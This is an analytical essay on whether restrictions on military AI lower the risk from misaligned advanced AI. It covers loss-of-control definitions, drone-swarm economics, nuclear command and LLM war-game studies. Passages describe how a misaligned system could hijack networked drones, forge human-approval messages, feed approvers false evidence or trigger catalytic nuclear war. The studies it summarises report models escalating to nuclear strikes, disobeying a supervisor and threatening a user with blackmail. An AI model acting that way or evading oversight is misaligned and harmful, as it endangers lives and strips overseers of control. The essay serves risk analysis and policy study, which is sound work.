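# Do limits on military AI reduce the risk from misaligned advanced AI?

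## What is restricted, what is feared, and how the two could be connected

Military AI is any artificial intelligence that armed forces use, from software that plans supply runs or sorts intelligence to drones that find their own targets. Many governments, campaign groups and researchers want to limit it. Their main reasons are humanitarian and legal: machines may kill civilians, and perhaps no one will be held responsible for the deaths. Some also argue that limits on military AI make humanity less likely to lose control of a far more capable AI system whose goals nobody intended.

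Autonomous weapons are weapons that, once activated, select and attack targets without further human action. Banning them might spare many civilians without changing the danger from advanced AI. Someone can also believe in that wider danger and still not want a ban. Founders Pledge's *Autonomous weapon systems and military artificial intelligence (AI) applications report*, which advises donors, describes autonomous weapons as a "threat multiplier" for great-power war, nuclear instability and AI safety. Yet it steers donors away from a treaty ban and towards research and confidence-building measures, modest steps that make rivals less likely to misread each other.

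The systems people restrict also differ from the ones they fear. The software that lets a drone recognise a tank is narrow and cannot plan a campaign, write code or deceive anyone. Safety researchers worry about advanced AI, meaning general-purpose systems at least as capable as today's best models, including systems more capable than people. A rule about tank-recognition software can affect that danger only through intermediate steps, so the argument that it reduces the risk depends on how plausible those steps are.

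### Misalignment and loss of control

An AI system is misaligned when it pursues goals, or acts in ways, that its developers and users did not intend and would reject. This can happen without malice, because developers train a modern model instead of writing out its behaviour, and they cannot fully predict the result. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes two ways misalignment can arise. In goal misspecification, people give the system a goal that poorly represents the one they intend. In one experiment, feedback from human evaluators made AI systems better at convincing the evaluators that an answer was correct, but no better at producing correct answers. In goal misgeneralisation, the system learns the wrong goal from its training. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went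 to the old spot.

Loss of control means that people can no longer correct, stop or replace an AI system whose actions matter greatly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reserves the term for cases where the system operates outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. For this to happen, the system needs the capability to undermine control, a propensity to use that capability, and a deployment that gives it the opportunity. Opportunity depends on how critical the surrounding systems are, what channels the AI has for affecting the world, and what it has permission to do. A military deployment can involve highly critical systems, many channels and broad permissions. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the safety organisation Apollo Research, accordingly class military use as a "high-stakes" setting, along with critical national infrastructure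 and AI research.

A system can be misaligned and still under control. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) notes that a perfectly aligned system stays controllable, but that sufficient safety measures might also contain an unaligned one. For example, an early version of one leading chatbot told a user that it could blackmail and hack them. No one intended that output, but the chatbot remained under control.

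Sources differ on which borderline cases count as "loss of control". *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* includes cases in which people passively cede control, as well as cases in which an AI system actively undermines it. The passive kind matters for armed forces because a staff that hands over one decision after another may be unable to take them back without losing a war. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, go further and define control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. By that definition, people can lose some control to AI far below superintelligence, and have long been able to. That may well be true, but the definition is too broad for the claim about military limits, which concerns an advanced system that people cannot stop. Military jargon adds to the confusion, since Stix and colleagues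 found defence documents in which "loss of control" means an enemy seizing an autonomous or nuclear weapon, a leak of information, or a near-miss in air combat.

### Malfunction, misuse and accidental war

Three other harms often appear in the same debate. All of the examples below are scenarios, not incidents.

An autonomous weapon can malfunction. The US Department of Defense's first directive on such weapons, in 2012, aimed to reduce failures that could lead to "unintended engagements". The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) quoted the directive's list of causes, which includes human error, coding mistakes, degraded communications and enemy cyberattack. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a targeting model that was trained in forests and misidentifies vehicles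 in a desert. Such an error may kill people, but the model has no goal that correction would interfere with, so the unit can ground the drones and have engineers retrain the model.

A person can misuse an AI system that works as intended. If an officer orders a drone swarm to fire on protesters and it does, the swarm is not misaligned from the officer's point of view, and a more obedient swarm would make matters worse. Misuse is harder to separate from misalignment when someone deliberately directs an AI system to escape human control. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* treats this as a route to loss of control distinct from misalignment, because the harmful intention is human.

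A war can escalate by accident. In another scenario from Simmons-Edler and colleagues, a system patrolling a tense border mistakes warning shots for an attack and returns fire. If the other side has similar systems, a battle may begin before either government knows about it. The fault lies in how the systems interact, and each may have worked as its designers specified.

A borderline case would be a targeting system that an army trains to destroy as many enemy vehicles as possible, scored by the system's own camera count. The system learns to hit burnt-out wrecks repeatedly because every hit adds a point. Engineers would probably log this as a malfunction, but by the definition above it is misalignment, specifically goal misspecification, because the system competently pursues a goal that its commanders would reject. However, the system does not model its operators, cannot hide from them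 that it is hitting wrecks, and does not resist being switched off. The case would look quite different if the army trained a general-purpose model on the same score and that model also wrote the reports from which commanders learn what it hit.

Stix and colleagues would object to drawing this line so firmly. They argue that once highly advanced systems have enough access and permissions, a "pure malfunction" could cause a loss of control, as misalignment could, and that such malfunctions might occur even if researchers solved alignment. If they are right, keeping such systems away from weapons has a benefit that an estimate of misalignment risk leaves out. A limit that prevents an accidental war would also be worth having for that alone, but it lowers the risk from misaligned AI only if the war would have changed how people build or supervise advanced systems, or what those systems could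 do.

### What the restrictions limit

"Limits on military AI" covers at least six kinds of rule, and they constrain very different things.

Some proposals would prohibit a class of weapon, but no treaty bans autonomous weapons as a class. In November 2026, the 128 states in the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons could not agree on a mandate to negotiate such a ban, as Ziegler reported in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (2026). Part of the difficulty is defining the class. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026) notes that the Israeli Harpy, a drone from the early 1990s that finds and destroys enemy radars, arguably already meets the Pentagon's definition.

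Other rules require human control, meaning that a person must decide on an attack or be able to stop it. The United States has a loose version in Directive 3000.09, which requires that operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment". When the Pentagon revised the directive in 2023, an official told Breaking Defense and other reporters that it bans no particular weapon. The White House ordered a further update in 2026. Such rules can leave the machine's abilities intact. According to Just Security, Anduril's Altius drones can carry out a whole mission alone but reportedly wait for an operator's decision before they attack. That restraint is partly operating procedure, and a misaligned system that gained control of the drones would have no reason to follow it.

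In November 2024, the presidents of the United States and China affirmed that people should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, a political commitment without the force of a treaty. An expert commission has since recommended barring AI programs from ever authorising a nuclear strike, according to *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*, from the Canadian think tank CIGI.

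AI companies can also set limits, and some forbid certain military uses of their models in their terms. In February 2026, Anthropic was in an open dispute with the Pentagon, partly over the use of its model Claude in fully autonomous weapons.

Testing rules restrict how a system enters service, regardless of what it does afterward. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 covers both testing and deployment, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. Simmons-Edler and colleagues write that no binding standards govern how military AI systems are designed, validated or deployed. This is true between states but too strong for the United States, since the directive sets requirements for the Pentagon's own weapons. They are also right that general principles of human oversight give a tester little to measure.

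The last of the six kinds of limit covers the development of advanced AI itself, and is the only one aimed directly at the feared system. California's Senate Bill 53 lists loss of control among the incidents that developers of the most advanced models should identify and report, and the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI lists it among the risks that they should assess and mitigate.

Decision-support systems fit badly into this scheme because they advise commanders, for example by proposing targets, while a person formally decides. According to Just Security, it is unclear where the Pentagon's definitions would place AI agents that plan and carry out multi-step actions alongside a human staff. General-purpose models can enter the armed forces through decision-support software. Simmons-Edler and colleagues list Defense Llama, a Scale AI product for command, targeting and synthesizing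 reports. A treaty that covers only weapons could leave out such software entirely.

### Risk as a product of three probabilities

To see what a given limit would do, it helps to break the catastrophe into stages. Fix a period, say the next thirty years, and define three probabilities:

- D is the probability that somebody builds a dangerously misaligned advanced system.
- F is the probability, given D, that the system acts on its goals and nobody stops it in time.
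- H is the probability, given F, that the result is catastrophic: deaths in the many millions, or the lasting removal of people from power over their own affairs.

The risk is D × F × H. Because F and H are conditional probabilities, the product does not assume that the stages are independent. Of the three conditions in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, capability and propensity fall mostly under D, and opportunity mostly under F. H is a separate term because losing control need not end in disaster. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) says that even cases in which nobody can regain control vary in severity, and that not all lead to extinction or catastrophe.

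As an invented example, suppose D is 0.2, F is 0.3 and H is 0.5. The risk is then 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.03, or 3%. If a limit on military AI cuts H by a tenth, to 0.45, the risk falls to 0.027. But if the limit also moves the work to a less careful developer, and D rises by a tenth, to 0.22, the risk is 0.22 × 0.3 × 0.45 = 0.0297. That rise in D cancels nine tenths of the reduction, and a rise of a ninth would cancel all of it.

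That last result does not depend on the starting values. Proportional changes multiply, so a cut of a tenth and a rise of a tenth always leave 0.9 × 1.1 = 0.99 of the original risk, whether it began at 3 per cent or 0.003 per cent. People who disagree greatly about the danger of AI can therefore agree on whether a policy helps or hurts. They will still disagree about how much it matters, because the same proportional change has a smaller absolute effect when the original risk is smaller.

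Reducing H by a tenth is also hard, because military weapons are only one of several routes by which catastrophe could come. If a fifth of the catastrophic outcomes would come through such weapons, then to reduce H by a tenth, a limit has to block half of those without diverting the system to another route. A policy that merely delays a dangerous system beyond the thirty years makes D look smaller, but the benefit lasts only if people use the extra years to make the system safer or easier to stop.

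### The claimed links

Advocates and critics of military limits have between them proposed seven ways in which rules on military AI could bear on this risk.

| Claimed link | Factor it would change |
|---|---|
| A misaligned system has fewer means of mass harm if armed forces keep AI away from weapons and nuclear launch. | H |
| Limits on AI weapons calm military rivalry, so developers of advanced AI feel less pressure to cut safety work. | D and F |
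| With less AI research under military secrecy, outside researchers can find and fix more flaws. | D and F |
| Armed forces that must show their systems to be reliable pay for testing methods that advanced AI also needs. | D and F |
| When developers refuse certain military uses, their most capable models stay out of settings where a failure is hard to stop. | F and H |
| States that negotiate a weapons treaty gain the trust and the inspection methods for a later agreement on advanced AI. | D |
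| Safety rules for advanced AI that also cover the armed forces leave no unsupervised place in which to build it. | D and F |

Several of these links can also increase the risk. A developer's refusal may only cause displacement, in which the restricted activity continues with another supplier, in another country or in secret. A ban may also shrink the military market for reliable systems, and so reduce the money for testing. Simmons-Edler and colleagues describe governments that invest heavily because they cannot tell how much AI weapons will matter, which prompts their rivals to do the same. A limit might slow this rivalry, or it might shift the competition from weapons to advanced AI.

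### Why the question is hard to test

The catastrophe has not happened, so nobody can count how often it occurs under each policy. With the invented numbers above, a hundred runs of history would contain about three catastrophes without the limit and 2.7 with it. We can observe only one run, which is too few to detect that difference.

Experts also disagree about how large the risk is to begin with. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, some think outcomes as extreme as human extinction are plausible. Others expect that AI systems will never have the capabilities to cause such outcomes, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour first.

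Laboratory evidence only partly narrows the disagreement. Uuk and colleagues graded 19 studies of eight properties that could contribute to loss of control, such as strategic deception and self-preservation. They assessed whether each test measured what it was meant to measure, whether it covered the whole property, and whether the result would hold outside the laboratory. Overall they judged loss of control "weakly plausible", a grade that reflects the quality and direction of the evidence, not the probability of the outcome. Deception had the broadest support. The two available studies of autonomous replication, a system's ability to copy itself and keep running, pointed in opposite directions, and the evidence on situational awareness leaned against it. No study scored high on whether its findings carry over to real use. Perhaps no study of the most dangerous properties can, because a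 fully realistic test would give a system a real chance to escape.

Two of the six authors work at the Future of Life Institute, whose Max Tegmark attacked the Geneva outcome as an "empty agreement", as Løvold reported in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026). Bias from that affiliation would probably have produced a higher grade than "weakly plausible", so the cautious verdict is to their credit. The verdict is also out of date, because the studies tested systems released up to mid-2025, and a weak grade for those is little evidence about the models of late 2026.

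All of this bears on D and F, but not on how a military restriction would affect either of them. There is even less evidence on that question, because few restrictions have been in force long enough, or bind tightly enough, for anyone to compare before and after. Researchers can examine the steps between a restriction and its possible effects: whether earlier arms treaties slowed the spending they were meant to slow, whether classified programmes have kept safety findings from people who needed them, and whether a supplier's refusal left a military without a capability or merely with a different supplier. Such evidence can show that a step fails, but it can seldom show how large an effect the step has when it works.

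## Weapons as a means of harm for a misaligned system

The most direct argument for military limits concerns what happens after people lose control of a misaligned system. It has three premises: the damage the system can do depends on the force it can command, restrictions on military AI reduce that force, and the system could not easily find a substitute. If all three hold, a limit lowers H, the probability that a loss of control ends in catastrophe, even if it does nothing to prevent the loss of control.

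The argument is that a misaligned AI system could take over autonomous weapons that are far less capable than it is and need not be misaligned themselves. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, classify autonomous weapons as a misuse risk, where people deliberately do harm with AI, and treat misalignment separately. That classification suits a drone, which has hardly any goals of its own. Turchin, in *Could slaughterbots wipe out humanity?*, counts takeover by a more capable AI among the ways a robot army could come to kill on a global scale. Slaughterbots, named after a 2017 film by the Future of Life Institute, are small drones that each recognise and kill one person. Turchin argues that once a robot army exists, killing everyone takes very little computation, and gives a short program for doing so: find a human, kill the human, repeat. Armed forces would already have done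 the difficult work of building machines that can find and reach people.

### How much force a drone fleet would give

In *Why those who care about catastrophic and existential risk should care about autonomous weapons*, Aguirre (2020) counts a weapon as one of mass destruction if a single person can kill many people with it without much support, such as an army to command. Guns, aircraft and tanks do not qualify, because the deaths they cause grow roughly with the number of people who operate them. Swarms of small anti-personnel drones would qualify. Not needing soldiers matters even more for a misaligned system than for a dictator, because soldiers may refuse a monstrous order, or at least ask who sent it.

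Aguirre also estimated the cost of such killing. A drone might cost $100 to make in bulk, and delivery would double that. If half the drones succeed, each death costs $400, so 100,000 deaths cost $40 million. Aguirre considers that as cost-effective as a nuclear weapon and far cheaper to develop. Founders Pledge's *What happens when war gets automated?* reports that Ukrainian drones can now kill a Russian soldier for around $1,000, which makes Aguirre's estimate look more plausible. The two figures measure different things, however, since soldiers take cover and shoot back, while many of Ukraine's drones still have a skilled human pilot.

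Bogosian, in a long reply to Aguirre, doubts that cheap drones could reach enough people. A $100 micro-drone has a range of only about 100 metres, and consumer models that fly one to eight kilometres cost hundreds or thousands of dollars. At 20 kilometres an hour, a swarm released from one shipping container would need half an hour to cover a radius of ten kilometres. By then the explosions would have raised the alarm, most people would be inside buildings or vehicles, and the drones would soon run out of power. More release points would shorten the flights but make the attack harder to time. Cities that expected such attacks could also launch defensive drones.

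Aguirre replied that in this scenario defenders protect every soft target while attackers hardly improve, and that even then the defences would be very expensive. Bogosian answered that anyone who imagines better offence should imagine better defence too. They disagree about whether attackers or defenders will improve faster, and neither had measurements to offer.

Turchin asked what it would take to kill everybody. The model assumes ten billion people, one drone per death and no defences. At $30 each, the price of a small camera drone in 2018, the drones alone would cost $300 billion. Turchin takes $100 billion as the most a superpower would spend on such a weapon, which allows $10 a drone. For swarms to become a global catastrophic risk, Turchin sets four conditions:

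- Artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human abilities, arrives late compared with progress in narrow AI and manufacturing.
- Drones become very cheap, at less than a dollar each.
- Defences lag behind.
- Great powers adopt swarms as a strategic weapon for use against civilians.

Even then, Turchin thinks swarms alone would probably not end humanity, though they could contribute to the collapse of civilisation in a world war.

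Turchin's scenario of dangerous drone swarms assumes that highly capable AI arrives late, which complicates the argument that weapons would give a misaligned system access to force. If such AI arrives early, a misaligned system will have fewer and worse drones to seize, unless AI has also made manufacturing much cheaper by then.

Maas, Matteucci and Cooke, in a 2022 book chapter on military AI, conclude that swarms are not yet a global catastrophic risk, which they define as one that could cause at least a million deaths across several regions. They doubt that swarms would be cheaper than existing weapons of mass destruction or that industry could make enough of them. They cite a 2019 forecast that the whole world would buy 2,000 attack drones over the following decade. The war in Ukraine has shown that forecast to be far too low, which weakens their argument about industry. At Aguirre's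 success rate, killing a million people would take two million drones and $400 million, and people bought about five million consumer drones in 2020. Range, delivery and defence are therefore bigger obstacles than price.

Some of these objections apply less to a misaligned system than to the terrorists whom Bogosian mostly had in mind. Terrorists would struggle to buy hundreds of thousands of drones unnoticed, whereas a system that hijacked a state's fleet would get drones the state had already paid for, along with the trucks and ships that carry them. However, it would get only existing drones, in the places where the army keeps them. A hijacked fleet could probably devastate a city, but it would need far more drones or deadlier cargo to kill many millions. Maas and colleagues list drones that carry chemical, biological or nuclear weapons among the cases researchers have barely studied.

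### What a restriction takes away

Whether a limit on military AI reduces the force available to a misaligned system depends on how the limit affects the hardware. For example, three armies could each have 10,000 identical attack drones.

In a fully autonomous drone fleet, a commander sends an area and a description of the targets, and the drones find and attack them on their own. A misaligned system inside the command network would need to send only one false order. Once the drones had left, jamming their radio link would not stop them because they would no longer need it. One advantage of autonomy is that drones flying without a link cannot receive a false order in mid-air, so the system would have to reach them before launch, for example through a software update.

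Another army requires a person to approve every attack over a network. Its drones have the same capabilities as the autonomous ones, but they wait for permission, as Anduril's Altius drones reportedly do. That permission is a message, which a misaligned system could forge if it controlled the network. However, the system would have to keep the link open, and defenders could try to jam it. Operators would also see their drones attacking without their approval, unless the system controlled their screens too. The approval rule therefore gives defenders some time and some chance of discovering the hijacking, but it doesn't remove the drones that a system could hijack.

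A third army keeps its drones off every network, and each one needs a crew beside it with a cable and a physical key. A distant system cannot command these drones, so it would have to deceive or bribe the crews one after another, and any of them might report it. This arrangement limits the drones' range and coordination.

A ban on autonomous attack would require human approval for a drone fleet's attacks, but it would not require taking the drones off the network, which would remove most of the force from a misaligned system's reach. Aguirre concedes something close to this in a footnote, writing that swarms with human pilots should offer most of the advantages of autonomous ones, except where an enemy can block the signal. A remotely piloted fleet has to accept commands from afar to work, which is also what a hijacker needs it to do.

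If states comply, a ban on making or owning a class of weapon protects against a misaligned system better than a rule about how the weapon is used, because the system cannot seize weapons that were never built. Aguirre would begin with small anti-personnel drones, which have high potential for abuse and offer major powers relatively little military advantage. That is also a sensible first step for limiting what a misaligned system could seize, although it would not cover larger armed drones and missiles.

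### What a system could use instead

A capable system without weapons might attack through computer networks, arrange for someone to make a pathogen, persuade people to fight one another, or hire them. Some of these methods look cheaper than drones. Maas and colleagues cite a 1969 United Nations study that estimated the cost of causing one civilian casualty per square kilometre at $1 with biological weapons, $600 with chemical, $800 with nuclear and roughly $2,000 with conventional ones. The figures are badly out of date, but Turchin also expects biological agents to cost perhaps thousands of times less than a drone swarm that could kill everyone.

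Some safety researchers regard autonomous weapons as a distraction. They argue, roughly, that a misaligned system people can eventually stop is not the kind that would end humanity, and that one they can never stop could have acquired weapons without their help. On this view, it doesn't matter in either case whether an army gave the system weapons at the start.

This argument works only if extinction is the only outcome that counts. H also covers deaths in the many millions, and people might stop a system only after it had killed that many. The argument also leaves out moderately capable systems, which could escape control and use a fleet someone else had built, but could not design a pathogen or run a secret factory. Access to weapons may determine how much harm these systems do.

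Suppose, using invented figures, that 30% of the systems that escape control are weak, 40% are middling and 30% are strong, and that they cause a catastrophe in 10%, 50% and 90% of cases respectively. H, the overall chance that an escaped system causes a catastrophe, is then 0.03 + 0.20 + 0.27 = 0.50. A limit that kept weapons out of reach might halve the figure for middling systems and change nothing for the others. H would then fall to 0.40, a reduction of 20%. If the limit only added human approval over a network, and cut the middling figure from 50% to 45%, H would fall to 0.48, a reduction of 4%. The benefit also depends on how long AI stays in the middling range. If developers pass through it in a year, most of the systems that escape may be strong.

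Even a strong system might find weapons hard to replace for some purposes. A pathogen can kill, but it cannot guard a data centre or hold a power station. Aguirre points out that autonomous weapons, unlike other weapons of mass destruction, leave territory largely undamaged, so they are much better for seizing it. A system that depended on its servers would therefore have a strong reason to prefer autonomous weapons. Armed drones around those servers would also make the system harder to switch off, so access to weapons could raise F, the probability that nobody stops it in time, as well as H. Hired guards could do the same job, but less reliably, because they get tired, reveal secrets and change sides.

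### Nuclear command

For nuclear weapons, the first premise holds without qualification. Maas and colleagues cite an estimate that the 1962 American war plan would have killed 285 million people in the target countries alone. A misaligned system would need only one launch, by people or machines, or a war between two nuclear-armed states, rather than a swarm or a factory.

They describe six routes by which AI could lead to nuclear escalation. The last two columns of this table are an assessment of how each route applies to a misaligned system.

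| Route to escalation | Would it stop if only people could order a launch? | Could a misaligned system exploit it? |
|---|---|---|
| AI authorises launches or chooses targets and attack patterns. | Launches yes, target lists not necessarily | Yes, directly |
| AI speeds up a conflict, or leaders fear that it will, and they decide in haste. | No | Only by adding to the pressure |
| AI runs systems around the nuclear forces, such as power grids or the transport of warheads. | No | Yes, if it controls them |
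| AI spreads false or confusing information to leaders and the public. | No | Yes |
| AI helps someone break into nuclear command systems. | No | Yes |
| AI makes hidden forces such as submarines easier to find, so a first strike looks more attractive. | No | Hardly |

The rule that governments have discussed, that people must decide on nuclear use, would only partly block one way a misaligned system could use weapons to cause harm. Few governments want to automate nuclear launch, too. Maas and colleagues found little serious interest in it, and senior American defence officials had ruled it out. The Soviet Union came closest with Perimeter, which could launch the arsenal semi-automatically if it detected an attack and lost contact with the Kremlin, but still kept a few people in the process.

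For a misaligned system, the more promising method may be what Maas and colleagues call catalytic escalation, in which a third party triggers a war between two countries by tampering with the nuclear command systems of one. They apply the term to malicious actors generally, but a misaligned AI could be that third party. It would have to convince one government that another had attacked, but it would need no launch authority because people would launch the weapons themselves.

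The rule nevertheless has some official standing. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed it in Lima in November 2024, and Congress wrote a version of it into the annual defence act within weeks. Nextgov's *FY2025 NDAA angles to enhance DOD's AI and quantum sciences capabilities* (2024) reports that the provision states a policy that presidential decisions to use nuclear weapons require "positive human action". AGORA's *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*, an entry in a database of AI laws, adds that AI should not undermine nuclear safeguards or alter the way commanders check that an order is genuine. The section is headed "Sense of Congress", a form Congress normally uses to express an opinion without creating an enforceable duty. The provision also allows AI to be used in early warning and strategic communications as long as people authorise any use of the weapons, according to *U.S. Sets Historic AI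 Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA* by Encode, an advocacy group that helped to develop the provision.

Congress has since taken up broader questions. The defence act for 2026 requires a Pentagon committee on advanced AI and AGI, and drafts of the 2027 act contain provisions on autonomous weapons, according to LawAI, a legal research institute.

The commitment between the two governments has become wider and vaguer. Donald Trump and Xi agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel on AI safety (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). After they met again in Shenzhen in November, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, announced that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (Lawder and Chiacu, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Reuters). A week later, Udinmwen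 (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, noted that neither side had explained how this would work. The Lima statement called for human control but covered only nuclear use. As Bessent described it, the Shenzhen understanding covers all military decisions that use AI but calls only for humans to be "involved", which could mean no more than an officer glancing at a screen.

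### War games with language models

Armed forces are beginning to use language models, the technology behind chatbots, for analysis and planning. Researchers have therefore tested these models in simulated crises, and people often cite the results as evidence that AI with access to weapons would be dangerous.

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known early experiment. Five models, including GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama 2, made decisions for rival nations in scenarios that included an invasion and a cyberattack. All five escalated in ways that were hard to predict and tended to build up arms against each other. Peaceful actions still outnumbered escalatory ones, and nuclear strikes were rare. These models are now obsolete, so the study is mainly of historical interest.

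*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) reports much more alarming results from newer models. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games as the leaders of opposing nuclear powers. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The 30 options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Both sides moved at the same time, and the program occasionally replaced a model's choice with a more violent one to simulate accidents.

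Models used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield, in 95% of the games and threatened a strategic nuclear strike in 76%. No model ever chose any of the eight options that were concessions. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in every game with one. All-out nuclear war happened in three games. Gemini chose it in one, and in the other two GPT-5.2 chose a lower level of escalation, which the accident rule raised to all-out war.

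It is unclear how much this reflects the models and how much it reflects the game. Payne calls the scenarios deliberately artificial. The instructions gave one leader a taste for risk, and some told the player that the opportunity might not come again. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) ran a similar crisis without assigning either side a goal, and their models found ways out of it, even after one side received tactical nuclear weapons. When they also told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms, the models went to nuclear war. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times, and their players described their own moves instead of picking from a menu, so they cannot tell which difference from Payne's design mattered. Their result is still a good reason not to treat Payne's 95% as a property of the models.

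*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), a much larger test, points the same way. It gave eight models 151 scenarios, of which 76 concerned escalation. Varying which country the model advised and adding sentences about threats to the state's survival produced 9,514 prompts. Each model answered every prompt five times, for about 380,000 answers in all. In the escalation scenarios, the models chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons in 8% to 23% of answers, depending on the model. They chose actual use in less than 2% of answers.

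The answers were also unstable. Models gave the same answer in all five attempts on only 43% of the escalation prompts, and on 24% a model recommended a nuclear option in some attempts and a non-nuclear one in others. Models advising North Korea chose nuclear options 31% of the time, compared with 10% for those advising the United States. The difference may partly reflect those countries' real policies. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) describes a smaller experiment in which nine models decided the last round of a game where only their side had nuclear weapons and nobody could retaliate. The prompts differed only in language, and Jensen and colleagues report that some models recommended a strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English.

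The large test has its own weaknesses. It used single multiple-choice questions, had no human answers for comparison, and did not include the strongest models of late 2026. Four of the seven authors work at Scale AI, which sells language-model software for military use and might welcome a reassuring result. But the team published the prompts and responses, so others can check the work.

These experiments suggest that language models give erratic advice in a nuclear crisis, and that goals, deadlines and wording can push them towards escalation. That is a good reason to keep them away from such decisions. *Position: AI Is Not Ready for Strategic Conflicts* (Matlin, 2026) goes further and proposes that war games played by language models should not inform any policy without an auditable safety case.

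These games provide much less evidence about misalignment. League and Dawson's models went to nuclear war after they received an objective that invited it, which looks more like obedience than rebellion. The models in Payne's games deceived their opponents, which the rules allowed, but not the people running the experiment. A misaligned system would pursue goals its own side rejects or mislead its own commanders, and most of these games gave the models no opportunity to do either.

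Two findings come closer to showing misalignment. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, a 2026 position paper, describes simulations in which models disobeyed a supervisor's commands by launching nuclear strikes. If that holds up in other settings, it is clearly misaligned behaviour. In the other finding, GPT-5.2 behaved very differently under a deadline. Payne suspects that training had taught the model restraint that held in ordinary conditions but gave way under pressure, though he cannot see how OpenAI trained the model and does not claim to have proved this. If he is right, and the developers meant the restraint to be general, this would be goal misgeneralisation.

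### Whether human approval protects against a system that controls the evidence

Human approval helps only if the approver can tell a good request from a bad one. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation despite reasons to doubt it, already weakens this safeguard with ordinary software. Maas and colleagues mention it as one way an added safety feature can increase overall risk. Speed makes the problem worse. Founders Pledge writes that AI enabled the Israeli military to identify and strike targets in Gaza hundreds of times faster than before. If the same number of officers had to approve targets only a hundred times faster, an officer who used to spend an hour on each would have 36 seconds.

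A faulty system makes mistakes regardless of who is watching, and some look odd enough to catch. A misaligned system that understood its situation could send only requests that looked right. Suppose an officer with independent evidence catches nine false requests out of ten. If the system sends 20, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. But the officer also has a 90% chance of catching the first one, and if the staff then shut the system down, they never receive the other 19. Requiring approval is therefore much more effective if staff stop the system after a strange request than if they dismiss the request as a glitch and keep the system running.

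Both benefits disappear if the camera feed, the map and the intelligence summary all pass through the system that makes the request, because the officer then has nothing independent to compare the request with. Asking the system again would not help much, because consistent answers are not necessarily safe. Jensen and colleagues found that Gemini, the model with the most consistent answers on escalation, also chose nuclear use most often. A system with a settled aim of its own might be even more consistent.

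The approver therefore needs at least one source of evidence that does not run through the same software, such as a radar with its own crew and display, and enough time to consult it. Current nuclear rules do not guarantee this. Under Section 1638, AI must not interfere with the checks on an order as it passes from the president to the missiles. The path from the sensors to the president is less protected, because the policy allows AI in early warning. A president who personally ordered a launch in response to a false warning would still fully meet the requirement for positive human action.

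## Whether weapons limits slow the race to build advanced AI

Keeping weapons away from a misaligned system helps only once people have lost control of it, but military limits might also help earlier, while developers are still building the system. Advocates argue that military rivalry drives the race to advanced AI, that competitors cut safety work because each fears the other will get there first, and that limits on weapons would ease the rivalry. If they are right, a limit would lower D, the probability that somebody builds a dangerously misaligned system, and perhaps F as well, because developers in less of a hurry can build better ways to stop it.

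### Why racing developers might cut safety work

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model that later researchers have extended. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety, so precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with a probability equal to the winner's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster. A team that wins with a safety level of 0.7 has a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

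A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 minus its hostility towards that rival. At hostility 0 it doesn't care who wins, and at hostility 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues then look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can gain by changing only its own choice.

Suppose that team A has a capability of 1.0 and team B of 0.6, that both know this, and that hostility is 1. Team B gets nothing if it loses, whether or not A's AI works, so it will give up all its precautions for a chance of winning, which gives it a score of 0.6. Team A then has to cut its safety to 0.4 to stay just ahead, and the chance of disaster is 60%. Without team B, team A could have built the AI in complete safety.

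If hostility is only 0.5, team A can choose a safety level of 0.8 without team B trying to overtake it. B now expects a payoff of 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 if it loses. To overtake A, B would have to cut its own safety below 0.4, and would then expect less than 0.4 from winning, so it doesn't try. The chance of disaster falls from 60% to 20%. If the two teams were equally capable, any hostility above zero would lead both to abandon all precautions, and disaster would be certain.

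The percentages in the next table are chances of disaster, calculated with Armstrong and colleagues' formulas and averaged over many possible races. Each team's capability is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1.5.

| Teams | Hostility | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 33% | 30% |
| 2 | 1 | 25% | 50% | 52% |
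| 5 | 0.5 | 40% | 58% | 54% |
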